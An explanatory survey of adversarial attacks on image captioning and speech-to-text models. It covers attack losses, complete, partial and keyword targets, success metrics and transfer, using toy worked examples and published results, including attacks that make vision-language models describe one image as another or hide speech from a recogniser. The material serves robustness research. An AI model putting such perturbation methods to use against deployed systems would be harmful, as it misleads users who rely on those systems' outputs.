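# Adversarial attacks on image captioning and speech-to-text models: complete and partial target sequences

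## What does it mean to attack a model that answers with a sentence?

An image captioning model takes a picture and produces a sentence describing it. A speech-to-text model, or speech recogniser, takes a recording and produces a transcript. An adversarial attack on either makes a small change to the input, usually one that a person would hardly notice, so that the model produces different text, often text the attacker chose in advance. Researchers build such attacks mainly to measure robustness, because the smaller the change needed, the less anyone can rely on the model's output. The founding papers appeared between 2017 and 2020 and attacked systems that newer designs have overtaken, so their results are dated. The mathematics in this section still applies to both old and new models.

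### How a captioner produces a sentence

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), one of the captioners that early attacks targeted, has two parts. The encoder, a convolutional neural network, turns the image into a list of numbers, and the decoder, a recurrent network, writes the caption one word at a time. From each word to the next, the decoder carries a hidden state, which is a running summary of its inputs so far. It receives the image once, at the start, and after that the only new input at each step is the previous word.

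The decoder chooses from a fixed vocabulary, in this case every word that occurred at least five times in the training captions, plus a special start word and a special stop word that ends the sentence. At each step it gives every word in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

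Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If there are just two possible words and one has a logit 0.405 higher than the other, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

The probability of a whole sentence $S$ for an image $I$ follows from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the probability of each word given all the words before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

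$$\log P(S \mid I) = \sum_t \log P(S_t \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Decoding turns these numbers into one sentence. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, so no program can score them all. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search extends the $k$ best partial sentences at each step and keeps the best $k$ of the results. Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20, and found that greedy decoding scored about 2 points lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions. They later tried more beam sizes and were surprised to find that 3 worked best. A wider beam tends to find more probable sentences, but these were not always better captions.

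### A captioner small enough to compute by hand

A toy captioner makes all this concrete, and later sections compute with it. It writes exactly two words. For a certain image the first word is "dog" with probability 0.6 or "cat" with probability 0.4. After "dog" comes "sits" (0.3) or "runs" (0.7). After "cat" comes "sits" (0.9) or "runs" (0.1). The chain rule gives four sentences:

| Sentence | First word | Second word, given the first | Probability |
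|---|---|---|---|
| dog sits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| dog runs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| cat sits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| cat runs | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "dog", then "runs". A beam of two keeps both first words, scores all four sentences and also outputs "dog runs", because its entry, 0.42, is the largest.

A small change to the image can make greedy decoding and beam search disagree. Suppose the change lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.55, raises that of "cat" to 0.45, and leaves the second-word probabilities alone. Then "dog runs" has probability 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 and "cat sits" has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Beam search outputs "cat sits", while greedy decoding still starts with "dog" and outputs "dog runs". For the same image and network, an attack aimed at "cat sits" therefore succeeds only against beam search.

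### The model's own words and the target's words

To compute the probability of the second word, the decoder needs a first word as input. During training it receives the true previous word from the human caption, which is called teacher forcing. In use there is no true caption, so the decoder receives the word it has just produced. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) notes that teacher forcing speeds up early learning but creates a mismatch between training and use. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposes to address this mismatch by choosing randomly between the true word and the model's own at every training step, with the model's own becoming more likely as training goes on.

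An attacker faces the same choice of which words to feed the decoder. Suppose the target for the toy captioner is "cat sits". If the attacker feeds in the target's words, "cat" scores 0.4 against 0.6 for "dog", but "sits" after "cat" already leads by 0.9 to 0.1, so only the first word has to change. If the decoder receives its own words instead, the second step follows "dog", where "sits" scores 0.3 against 0.7. Both positions now look wrong, and any effort to raise "sits" after "dog" goes toward producing "dog sits", which is not the target.

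In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) present what they describe as the first attack on image captioners. When the target is a complete sentence, they feed its words to the model as input. This is safe with greedy decoding, because if each target word has the highest score given the target words before it, the decoder will pick each one in turn and receive it back as input until the sentence is complete. When the attacker specifies only a few keywords, there is no complete sentence to feed in, so they use the model's current caption and refresh it every few steps.

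### How a speech recogniser differs

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that uses a recurrent network. Its input is audio sampled 16,000 times per second. Preprocessing splits this into 50 frames per second, and the network gives each frame a probability distribution over the letters a to z, the space and a special blank. A three-second clip therefore yields 150 distributions, usually far more than the transcript has characters. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) scores a transcript by summing the probabilities of all the ways to spread it across the frames. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges repeats and drops the blanks. Beam search compares several frame-by-frame readings before choosing a phrase.

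In this design, the network never takes its own output as input. The distribution for frame 80 depends on the sound and the hidden state, regardless of which character was chosen at frame 79, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between feeding in the model's own words and feeding in the target's.

Many other current recognisers write token by token, as captioners do. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count 32 transformer decoders, 12 large language model decoders, 26 CTC decoders and 8 transducers (a third design) among open-source recognisers as of 27 March 2026, with hybrid systems counted twice. The transformer and large language model decoders condition each token on the ones before it. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) pairs the same type of speech encoder with either a single layer with CTC or a transformer decoder.

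Captioning has also moved from recurrent networks toward transformers. *Attention-Based Transformer Models for Image Captioning Across Languages* (Albadarneh, Hammo and Al-Kadi, 2025) still includes recurrent decoders alongside transformers in its description of a general captioner, but *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) traces a path from Show and Tell to systems such as BLIP-2, which connect a vision encoder to a large language model. A transformer looks back at all the earlier words directly, while a recurrent network compresses them into a hidden state. The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so it applies whichever network computes the factors.

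### What counts as an attack

The standard definitions come from image classification. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) take a valid input $x$ and an incorrect label $t$, and call a nearby input $x'$ a targeted adversarial example if the classifier assigns it the label $t$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. Captioners and speech recognisers output text instead of a label, and untargeted attacks on them are much less interesting. As Carlini and Wagner remark in their speech paper, making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does little for an attacker.

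The difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation, and its measured size is the distortion. Work on images most often uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any pixel, as Carlini and Wagner note in their speech paper. Chen and colleagues instead measure their attacks on captioners by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. They let pixels run from −1 to 1. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, the input size of one common encoder, has 268,203 values, so a distortion of 2 spread evenly over it moves each value by about 0.004, or half of one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Others let pixels run from 0 to 1, where the same change measures half as much, so distortions reported on different scales are not directly comparable.

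For sound, Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels. The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter. The perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's at −20 dB and a hundredth at −40 dB. They do not claim that either measure perfectly captures what people see or hear.

Both of their papers, and that of Chen and colleagues, use white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how changing each pixel or sound value would shift the output. Carlini and Wagner defend this generous assumption by arguing that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the result against the original. For speech, they also assume that the altered file goes straight into the recogniser, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

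### The objective

The attacker's problem in its plainest form is to find the smallest $\delta$ for which the model outputs the target. Gradient methods handle this badly, because the output jumps from one text to another and gives no sign of progress in between. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the requirement with an attack loss, a smoother quantity that falls as the output approaches the target, and add it to the distortion. Chen and colleagues write the result for captioning as

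$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \text{loss}(I+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad I+\delta \in [-1,1]^n$$

The condition on the right keeps every pixel within the range an image file can store. Chen and colleagues enforce it by writing the altered image as $\tanh(w + \text{arctanh}(I))$ and searching over $w$, instead of clipping values that fall outside the range. Since tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, no step of the search can leave the range. Carlini and Wagner's speech attack minimises the same kind of sum, but also limits the loudness of the added noise and lowers that limit step by step.

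The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to the attack loss relative to distortion. Suppose that in the toy captioner a perturbation of size $d$ reduces the logit gap of 0.405 between "dog" and "cat" by $d$, and let the loss be the gap that remains. The attacker minimises $c(0.405 - d) + d^2$, which is smallest at $d = c/2$. With $c = 0.4$, the perturbation has size $d = 0.2$, about half the gap remains, and greedy decoding still outputs "dog runs". The perturbation closes the gap only when $c$ reaches 0.81, and a slightly larger perturbation would then change the output to "cat sits". Raising $c$ further changes nothing in this example, because the loss is already zero.

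Carlini and Wagner found that when $c$ is large, the first steps of the search reduce the loss and ignore the distortion, so the final perturbation is larger than necessary. On images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the distortion grew with $c$. They recommend the smallest $c$ that works, which they find by binary search. Chen and colleagues use a similar method, starting at 1 and multiplying by ten until the attack succeeds.

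Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, show the trade-off on a real captioner. They attacked Show-Attend-and-Tell, a recurrent model that attends to different parts of the image for different words, with 5,000 complete target captions. Their constant multiplies the distortion instead of the loss, so it acts as $1/c$. Converted to $c$, the results for one of their two methods are:

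| $c$ | Success rate | Mean distortion (pixels from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 94.0% | 1.69 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 4.28 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 7.67 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 8.64 |

Going from 1 to 10 raises the success rate by about five percentage points but multiplies the distortion by two and a half. Going from 10 to 1,000 doubles the distortion again and barely raises the success rate. The mean distortions also include failed attempts, so the 0.27 in the first row mostly reflects perturbations that did not work, whereas Chen and colleagues average over successes only. Success rate and distortion therefore need to be reported together, since either alone gives little information about how robust a captioner is.

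## Why does an attack built for a classifier not simply carry over?

The objective in the last section, an attack loss plus the distortion, comes from work on image classifiers. The distortion term can stay the same for captioners and speech recognisers, but the loss has to change. A classifier gives each label one score, so an attacker can subtract the target label's score from the highest score among the other labels and push the difference below zero. Sentences complicate this in four ways.

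### What a sentence changes

The most obvious difference is the number of possible outputs. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, while a model that writes $N$ words from a vocabulary of $V$ words has $V^N$ possible outputs. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) puts the number of five-word English sequences at about $10^{26}$, assuming a vocabulary of 170,000 words. An attacker cannot score all of these to find the highest-scoring sequence other than the target.

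Each output word also depends on the ones before it. Xu and colleagues point out that losses for classifiers and object detectors split into independent terms with simple gradients, whereas dependence between words may make the gradient hard to compute. This is less of a problem for a complete target, because feeding in the target's words turns each factor in the chain rule of probability into an ordinary classification. It is harder when the attacker leaves some words free, because the probability of the fixed words is then a sum over every way of filling the gaps. With two free positions and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that sum has 100 million terms.

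These models produce text by decoding probabilities. Carlini and Wagner wanted a loss that is zero or less exactly when the recogniser outputs the target. The CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the transcript's probability, meets only half of this requirement. If it is zero, the output is the target, but the output usually matches the target long before the loss reaches zero. The toy captioner likewise outputs "dog runs" at a probability of 0.42, where the negative logarithm is still 0.87. An attack that keeps lowering the loss after the output matches the target adds unnecessary distortion.

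Finally, word error rate, the usual measure of speech-to-text error, gives the attacker no gradient to follow. It is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the output from a reference text, divided by the length of the reference. It depends only on the final text, so it jumps when a word changes and is flat in between. Classification accuracy has the same problem, but Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) note in *Houdini* that theory ties accuracy closely to its smooth substitutes, while no such guarantee connects word error rate to the CTC loss.

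### Fooling only the image network

Chen and colleagues tested whether a classifier attack carries over to a captioner. The encoder of their captioner, Show and Tell, is Inception-v3, a convolutional network that can also classify ImageNet photographs. They selected 800 photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, drew a random wrong label for each, and attacked the classifier alone, ignoring the decoder.

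ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms into "synsets" and links each synset to broader terms, called hypernyms. Chen and colleagues used only labels that shared at least one word with the captioner's vocabulary. They ran Carlini and Wagner's image-classifier attack and I-FGSM, which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. Both attacks changed the classifier's label to the target in every case.

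They then gave the altered photographs to the captioner. An attack counted as successful if the caption contained any word from the target's synset or from its hypernyms up to five levels above. If the target was "broccoli", a caption containing "vegetable" or "food" would pass. A caption containing "truck" would apparently pass too, because the hypernyms include "garden truck", an old name for market vegetables.

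| Attack | Success on the classifier | Success on the captioner | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100% | 34.5% | 15.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 22.4% | 2.87 |

Chen and colleagues' own attack, which computes gradients through the decoder as well, produced complete target captions 95.8% of the time with a mean distortion of 2.2. A likely reason for the gap is that a label records only which class scores highest, and very different internal features can lead to the same label. The decoder works from the features, so a perturbation that only just changes the label can leave most of the information about the original picture in them.

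The exact percentages call for some caution because Chen and colleagues don't report how often the captioner uses a qualifying word for a genuine photograph of the target class, so the highest score an attack could achieve is unknown. They also mention that training on captions had changed the encoder's parameters. If the classifier they attacked still had its original parameters, part of the drop in success comes from moving between two slightly different networks. Still, a fall from 100% under such a generous criterion is good evidence that attackers need to work through the decoder. The attack that did work through the decoder rarely failed, so the drop is not evidence that captioners are hard to fool.

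### One gradient step is not enough for sound

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step version of I-FGSM, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the same amount:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, t))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the fast gradient sign method works on images because networks are almost linear near an input, so the gradient there remains a good guide some distance away. Carlini and Wagner applied the method to audio and found that it could make a transcript wrong but was not effective for producing a chosen one.

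To see why, they plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from an original recording. One followed the FGSM direction, and the other led to an adversarial example already found by iterative search. Near the recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off, still too high to produce the target transcript. Along the other line, the loss fell more slowly at first but eventually dropped below 10, the level needed for the recogniser to output the target correctly. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A transcript with such a low probability can still be the most likely one because the remaining probability is spread over so many alternatives.

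Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of the single-step attack to the nonlinear conversion of sound into frequency features and to the many successive steps of the recurrent network, though they call their evidence preliminary. A sound classifier with the same preprocessing and recurrent layers would have both, so neither cause has much to do with the output being a sentence. Gradient attacks can still succeed when they take more steps, and the same researchers reached every target they tried with up to 5,000.

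### Houdini, a substitute for word error rate

Cisse and colleagues designed a loss called Houdini for measures like word error rate. Write $y$ for the correct transcript, $\hat{y}$ for the one the model predicts, $g$ for the model's score for a transcript, and $\ell$ for the word error rate between the two. Then

$$\bar{\ell}_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\, g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma \,\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

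where $\gamma$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The probability measures how far the prediction leads the correct transcript. It is one half when their scores are equal and approaches one as the lead grows. It varies smoothly with the input, which gives the attacker a gradient, and the word error rate multiplies it. Since the prediction is by definition the highest-scoring transcript, the probability is at least one half, and Houdini always lies between half the word error rate and the whole of it.

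The toy captioner illustrates the loss, with "dog runs" as the correct caption and log probabilities as scores. Before the attack, the captioner is right, so the error is zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. Cisse and colleagues therefore use some other output as $\hat{y}$, for example the runner-up. Here the runner-up is "cat sits", whose score is 0.154 lower. The probability term in the loss is 0.44 and both words differ, so the loss is also 0.44. The small image change from the last section gives "cat sits" a probability of 0.405 and "dog runs" 0.385. It raises the loss to 0.52, while the word error rate under beam search jumps from 0 to 100%.

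An older loss for structured outputs, the structured hinge loss, combines scores and errors by addition:

$$\max_{\hat{y}} \left[\, g(x,\hat{y}) + \ell(\hat{y}, y) \,\right] - g(x,y)$$

The hinge loss falls to zero only when the correct output's score exceeds every rival's by at least that rival's error. For the unaltered toy image, "cat sits" again gives the maximum, and the loss is 0.85 even though the captioner's output is correct. Finding the maximum requires a special search that adds each rival's error to its score, while Houdini needs only ordinary decoding. The hinge loss also grows without limit as the gap in scores widens, even if the number of wrong words stays the same. Houdini never exceeds the error, and this close tie to the task is its main appeal.

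The formula also has a weakness, which is that for a given pair of transcripts, the word error rate only scales the gradient, so it changes the length of a step but not its direction. In their speech experiments, Cisse and colleagues limited the largest change to any input value. Under that limit, their basic method uses only the sign of the gradient, so the word error rate affects the step only through the choice of $\hat{y}$. Any advantage over the CTC loss may therefore come from comparing two transcripts instead of lowering the probability of one.

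Houdini's advantage was large on speech. Cisse and colleagues attacked a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 on 2,620 clips of read English, with "Forty Two" as $\hat{y}$ for every clip. At the smallest distortion they tried, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate and 1.8 times the character error rate of an attack based on the CTC loss. In a listening test, about 100 people told altered clips from originals 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

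These attacks only had to spoil the transcript. Making the recogniser produce a chosen transcript worked much less well. When the target sounded unlike the original, the output was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. The output came closer to targets that sounded like the original. For a clip of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the recogniser wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on the vision systems they had also attacked, which located body joints and labelled image regions.

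Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner challenged this conclusion by reaching exact targets with the plain CTC loss that Houdini was meant to improve on. They attacked a different recogniser, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the difficulty lay in the search rather than the loss. A loss that closely tracks word error rate is most useful to an attacker who cares how many words are wrong, whereas an exact transcript requires an error of zero.

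### Does the number of possible outputs protect a model?

Chen and colleagues call attacks on captioners "strictly harder" than attacks on classifiers, partly because there are so many possible captions. If every caption is a label, the attacker must hit one label among almost infinitely many, and the inputs that produce it take up almost none of the search space. In *Seq2Sick* (2018), Cheng, Yi and colleagues make the same argument about models that turn one text into another, and conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers.

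Cheng and colleagues found that their attacks became harder as they required more keywords in the output. On a model that summarises news sentences, they succeeded 99.8% of the time with one keyword, 96.5% with two and 43.0% with three. The average number of input words they had to change rose from 2 to 9, out of about 30. On a translation model, success fell from 100% to 69.6%.

But these models take text as input, and text is discrete, so an attacker can't make very small changes to a word. Cheng and colleagues give this as the other reason for the robustness they report. Chen and colleagues used almost the same keyword loss on images, where small changes are possible, and their success rate stayed at 96% or above for one, two and three keywords. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the discrete input probably explains much of the fall in success.

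Counting possible captions also overstates the difficulty of the attack, because the chain rule splits a caption's probability into one factor per word. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs a ten-word target if each word is the most probable one given the words before it. With a vocabulary of 10,000, that makes ten conditions, or about 100,000 comparisons between pairs of words, so the attacker never has to consider the $10^{40}$ possible captions individually. Beam search adds some competing captions but doesn't make the attack much harder.

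An output can occupy a tiny share of the input space and still be close to the original input. For example, a model that reads 100 numbers between −1 and 1 and outputs the sign of each has $2^{100}$ possible outputs, about $10^{30}$, and each occupies an equal share of the input space. If all the numbers start at 0.01, an attacker can reach any of these outputs with an $\ell_2$ distortion of barely more than 0.1. A model that reads one number and outputs its sign needs a distortion of just over 0.01, so going from one number to 100 multiplies the number of outputs by about $10^{30}$ but the distortion by only ten.

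Carlini and Wagner's measurements on speech fit this pattern. Each extra character in the target multiplies the number of possible strings by 27 but adds about 0.1 dB of distortion, which makes the loudest point of the perturbation roughly 1% louder.

The proponents are right that more conditions should make an attack harder, other things being equal. In the example with signs, each condition has its own input value, whereas all the words of a caption depend on the same pixels, so a change that helps produce one word can hinder another. The high success rates also come from targets that the model could plausibly produce. Chen and colleagues took theirs from captions that the model had generated for other images, because a captioner that never saw a passive sentence in training cannot generate one. Cheng and colleagues likewise note that their models cannot generate some sentences. Near-perfect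 success on reachable targets therefore doesn't show how many sentences an attack cannot produce.

The precision of the target matters more when the attacker has to build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Olivier and colleagues tested this on a classifier with ten classes by dictating the top $k$ classes in order. On the network where they built the perturbations, success stayed above 95%. On a second network, it fell from over 30% for $k = 1$ to about 10%, the level of random guessing, as $k$ increased. They then trained five speech recognisers that differed only in their random starting point, and tried only to put the word "But" in front of the transcript. These perturbations worked on the other four recognisers 18% of the time on average. For whole-sentence targets, they cite a rate of 0% from *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems. The survey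 did record some transfer when the target was the recogniser's second most likely transcript: 6.5% for low-distortion perturbations and 40% for high-distortion ones. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah et al., 2022) lists vocabulary size and sequence size among six factors that affect targeted transfer.

The number of possible outputs only partly explains why attacks on speech recognisers fail to transfer. Olivier and colleagues found that whole-sentence attacks partly transfer between recognisers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. They suspect that this pretraining leads different models to learn more of the same features, though they did not verify this directly. In one comparison, perturbations built on pretrained models made other pretrained models output 25% to 46% of the target's characters correctly. On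 the same architecture without pretraining, they achieved only 4% to 8%, less than two unrelated sentences typically score. All the models compared chose from the same set of characters, so they had the same possible outputs.

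## How can an attacker specify the output, and when does the attack count as a success?

A target can be described as the set of outputs the attacker would accept, and the attack succeeds if the model's decoded output is in that set. The set contains one output if the attacker wants an exact sentence, and very many if the attacker only wants the word "dog" to appear. Describing every target this way makes such different demands comparable.

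### Targets as sets of outputs

A complete target fixes every word, so only one output counts as a success. That output may still differ very little from the original caption. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), a study of attacks that recolour photographs instead of adding faint noise, gives an example in which the second word of a caption becomes "dog" and all the other words stay the same. This target is complete because a change to any other word would make the attack fail.

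A partial target can fix words by position and leave the rest to the model. Xu and colleagues, who introduced this kind of target for captioners, write $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of fixed positions. If $s_t$ is the word the attacker dictates at position $t$, the acceptable outputs are

$$\{S : S_t = s_t \text{ for every } t \in \mathcal{O}\}$$

When $\mathcal{O}$ covers every position, the target is complete. A keyword target is looser because it fixes the words but not their positions. In Chen and colleagues' version, the keywords may appear anywhere and in any order.

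Attackers can also forbid words. *CaptionFool* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues (2022) on removing chosen words from captions. An untargeted attack makes the weakest demand of this type, forbidding only the original caption as a whole. Xu and colleagues tried this on Show-Attend-and-Tell by lowering the probability of the original caption, and the resulting captions were ungrammatical. They argue that counting such successes makes no sense because a huge number of meaningless word strings surround every meaningful caption.

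An attacker may want a speech recogniser to output no text at all, so as to hide speech from it. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack could do this, and that it worked slightly better if they also accepted transcripts made up only of spaces. A three-second clip has 150 frames, and its transcript is empty only if every frame is read as a blank. If each frame may be either a blank or a space, there are $2^{150}$ acceptable readings, or about $10^{45}$.

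With the last kind of target, the attack succeeds if the output is close enough to a reference text, either because its word error rate is below a limit or because its meaning is similar. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) use similarity of meaning to judge attacks on vision-language models, which use a large language model to answer questions about an image. The attacker picks a source photograph and a target photograph, and tries to make the model describe the first as if it were the second.

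### How large the sets are

Consider again the $10^{40}$ possible ten-word outputs from a vocabulary of 10,000. If the attacker fixes two positions, eight remain free, so $10{,}000^8 = 10^{32}$ outputs are acceptable. For one keyword anywhere, it is easiest to count the outputs that lack it, which have 9,999 options at each position, and subtract them from the total:

$$10{,}000^{10} - 9{,}999^{10} \approx 10^{37}$$

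This is about ten times the number of outputs with the keyword at one fixed position, because it can appear in any of ten positions.

| Target | Acceptable ten-word outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 1 |
| At most five of the ten words replaced | about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Two fixed positions | $10^{32}$ |
| Two different keywords anywhere | about $9 \times 10^{33}$ |
| One keyword anywhere | about $10^{37}$ |
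| One forbidden word | about $9.99 \times 10^{39}$ |
| Anything except the original | $10^{40} - 1$ |

The second row corresponds to a word error rate of at most 50% if replacements are the only errors. A target defined by meaning has no row, because the number of captions that match it depends on who judges the meaning. The counts include every meaningless string, such as "dog" repeated ten times, so they are much larger than the number of captions a model would write.

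### How the sets nest

Cutting words from a complete target produces a larger set that contains the original one. If an altered image makes the captioner write "a brown dog runs on the beach", the output also satisfies the target with "dog" fixed at the third position, and the keyword target "dog". The same altered image therefore reaches all three targets. It follows that if set $A$ lies inside set $B$, the smallest perturbation that reaches $B$ is no larger than the smallest that reaches $A$:

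$$\min_{\text{output} \in B} \|\delta\| \;\le\; \min_{\text{output} \in A} \|\delta\|$$

In the toy captioner with greedy decoding, "dog" leads "cat" by a logit gap of 0.405, and after "dog", "runs" leads "sits" by 0.847. Suppose that a perturbation of size $d$ can shrink either gap by $d$. Then the target "cat sits" requires a perturbation of about 0.405, because "sits" already leads after "cat", while "dog sits" requires about 0.847. An attacker who accepts any caption containing "sits" can aim for "cat sits", so this keyword target also requires about 0.405. That is about half the perturbation required for "dog sits", but no less than for "cat sits".

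The inequality only applies to nested sets. Changing "a cat on a bed" to "a dog on a bed" may well be easier than getting the word "giraffe" into the caption, even though far more captions satisfy the keyword target. Similarly, a complete target that reuses one of the original words, such as "a", is outside the set of outputs that contain none of them. The inequality also describes the best possible perturbation, which a search may fail to find.

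### Which outputs a model can reach

Some targets are impossible for a model to produce, whatever the input. A captioner cannot write a word outside its vocabulary. DeepSpeech has 50 frames per second, so it cannot produce more than 50 characters from a one-second clip, and a double letter needs an extra frame for the blank between the two letters. Carlini and Wagner chose their targets at random from incorrect transcripts that the model could theoretically produce.

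A target sentence may be unreachable even if all its words are in the model's vocabulary. Softmax gives the sentence some probability for every image, but the model outputs it only if decoding selects it, and decoding might select a different sentence for every possible image. Like Chen and colleagues, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking targets from the model's own captions. They attacked 1,000 photographs, drawing five targets for each from the model's captions of 4,000 other photographs. They then made six partial targets from each caption, three that left one, two or three words free and three that fixed only one, two or three words. An image that produces the complete caption also satisfies its partial targets, so these are reachable too, though a small perturbation may not be enough to reach them.

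Xu and colleagues also tried targets with passive sentences or attributive clauses, which their captioners rarely used. An attributive clause describes a noun, as in "a man who is riding a horse". Of three captioners, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced passive sentences. Show-and-Tell and a captioner trained by reinforcement learning produced only active ones, and none of the three produced attributive clauses. Xu and colleagues conclude that such systems lack the flexibility of human writers.

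This was a simple test without reported counts, and a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable image exists. Chen and colleagues' copy of Show-and-Tell did produce an attributive clause when it described an unaltered photograph as "A cake that is sitting on a table". Xu and colleagues' failure may therefore come from their trained copy of the model, their targets or their search, rather than from the design of Show-and-Tell.

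Newer models appear much less restricted. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used random lists of unrelated words as targets for InternVL-2.5, a vision-language model. The list begins "apple chair river happy walk", which is not a plausible description of a photograph. When the model was asked the same question used to build the perturbation, more than 90% of attacks succeeded for lists of up to 60 words, and the rate fell for longer lists. Large language models learn from far more varied text than a set of captions, which probably explains why they can produce such unusual sentences.

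### Measuring success

Exact match is the strictest measure. Chen and colleagues require it for complete captions, and Carlini and Wagner allow no misspellings or extra characters in a transcript. Wang and colleagues compare outputs character by character with five stock replies, so a missing full stop counts as a failure. In the recolouring study, the attack stops only when the caption has reached the target and no longer changes from one step to the next.

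Exact match treats an output with one wrong word the same as one that ignores the target altogether. Xu and colleagues therefore report two more measures alongside the success rate. Let $m$ be the number of fixed positions at which the output has the dictated word, and let $\mathcal{O}'$ be the fixed positions that the output is long enough to include. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{|\mathcal{O}'|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{|\mathcal{O}|}$$

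An output that stops early can have high precision but loses recall for every fixed position it doesn't reach. On Show-and-Tell, one method produced the complete target only 44% of the time, but its mean recall was 66%, so many failed outputs were partly right. These measures ignore everything outside the fixed positions, so an output that contains the whole target and then continues still scores 100%, unless the attacker also fixes the stop word.

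Chen and colleagues count a keyword attack as a success only if the model's top caption contains every keyword. They choose only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as keywords, since a word such as "a" would often appear without any attack. When attacks with three keywords failed, the captions still contained about 1.5 of the keywords on average.

Word error rate and BLEU measure how far an output is from the target as a whole. BLEU-1 is the share of the output's words that also occur in the target, with a penalty if the output is shorter, and BLEU-4 also takes into account matching runs of up to four words. Suppose the target is "a brown dog runs on the beach". None of these four outputs matches it exactly:

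| Output | Word error rate | Words in the right position | Has "dog" and "beach" | BLEU-1 | Same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog runs on the beach | 14% | 1 of 7 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| a brown cat runs on the beach | 14% | 6 of 7 | no | 0.86 | no |
| a puppy sprints along the shore | 71% | 1 of 7 | no | 0.28 | yes |
| the beach runs on a brown dog | 86% | 0 of 7 | yes | 1.00 | no |

The first two outputs have the same word error rate and almost the same BLEU-1 score. The first describes the correct scene, but leaving out "brown" moves every later word one place earlier, so only one word is in the right position. The second has six words in the right position but names the wrong animal. The last output is nonsense, yet it passes the keyword test and gets a perfect BLEU-1 score.

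The threshold for success matters as much as the measure. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) reports a 94% success rate for "partially targeted" attacks, which count as successful with a word error rate of up to 50%. Under the same noise limits, the success rate was 36% when the transcript had to match the target exactly.

Overlap scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Chen and colleagues found that when their attack missed the complete target, the model's top five captions had BLEU-1 scores of 0.57 to 0.73 against it, depending on the constant $c$. For comparison, two captioners describing the same unaltered photographs scored only 0.65 against each other. This suggests that many of the failures came close to the target, although the two comparisons use slightly different sets of captions. It also shows that a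 low overlap score can reflect a difference in wording alone.

Success can be judged by meaning instead of exact wording. Zini and colleagues give two descriptions to a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, and ask whether they match. For a targeted attack, the description of the altered photograph has to share "the same main idea, object, or action" with that of the target photograph. For an untargeted attack, it has to differ from the original description in one of these respects. The same pair of descriptions could reasonably meet both criteria. For example, "a dog runs on the beach" and "a horse runs on the beach" share an action but not an object.

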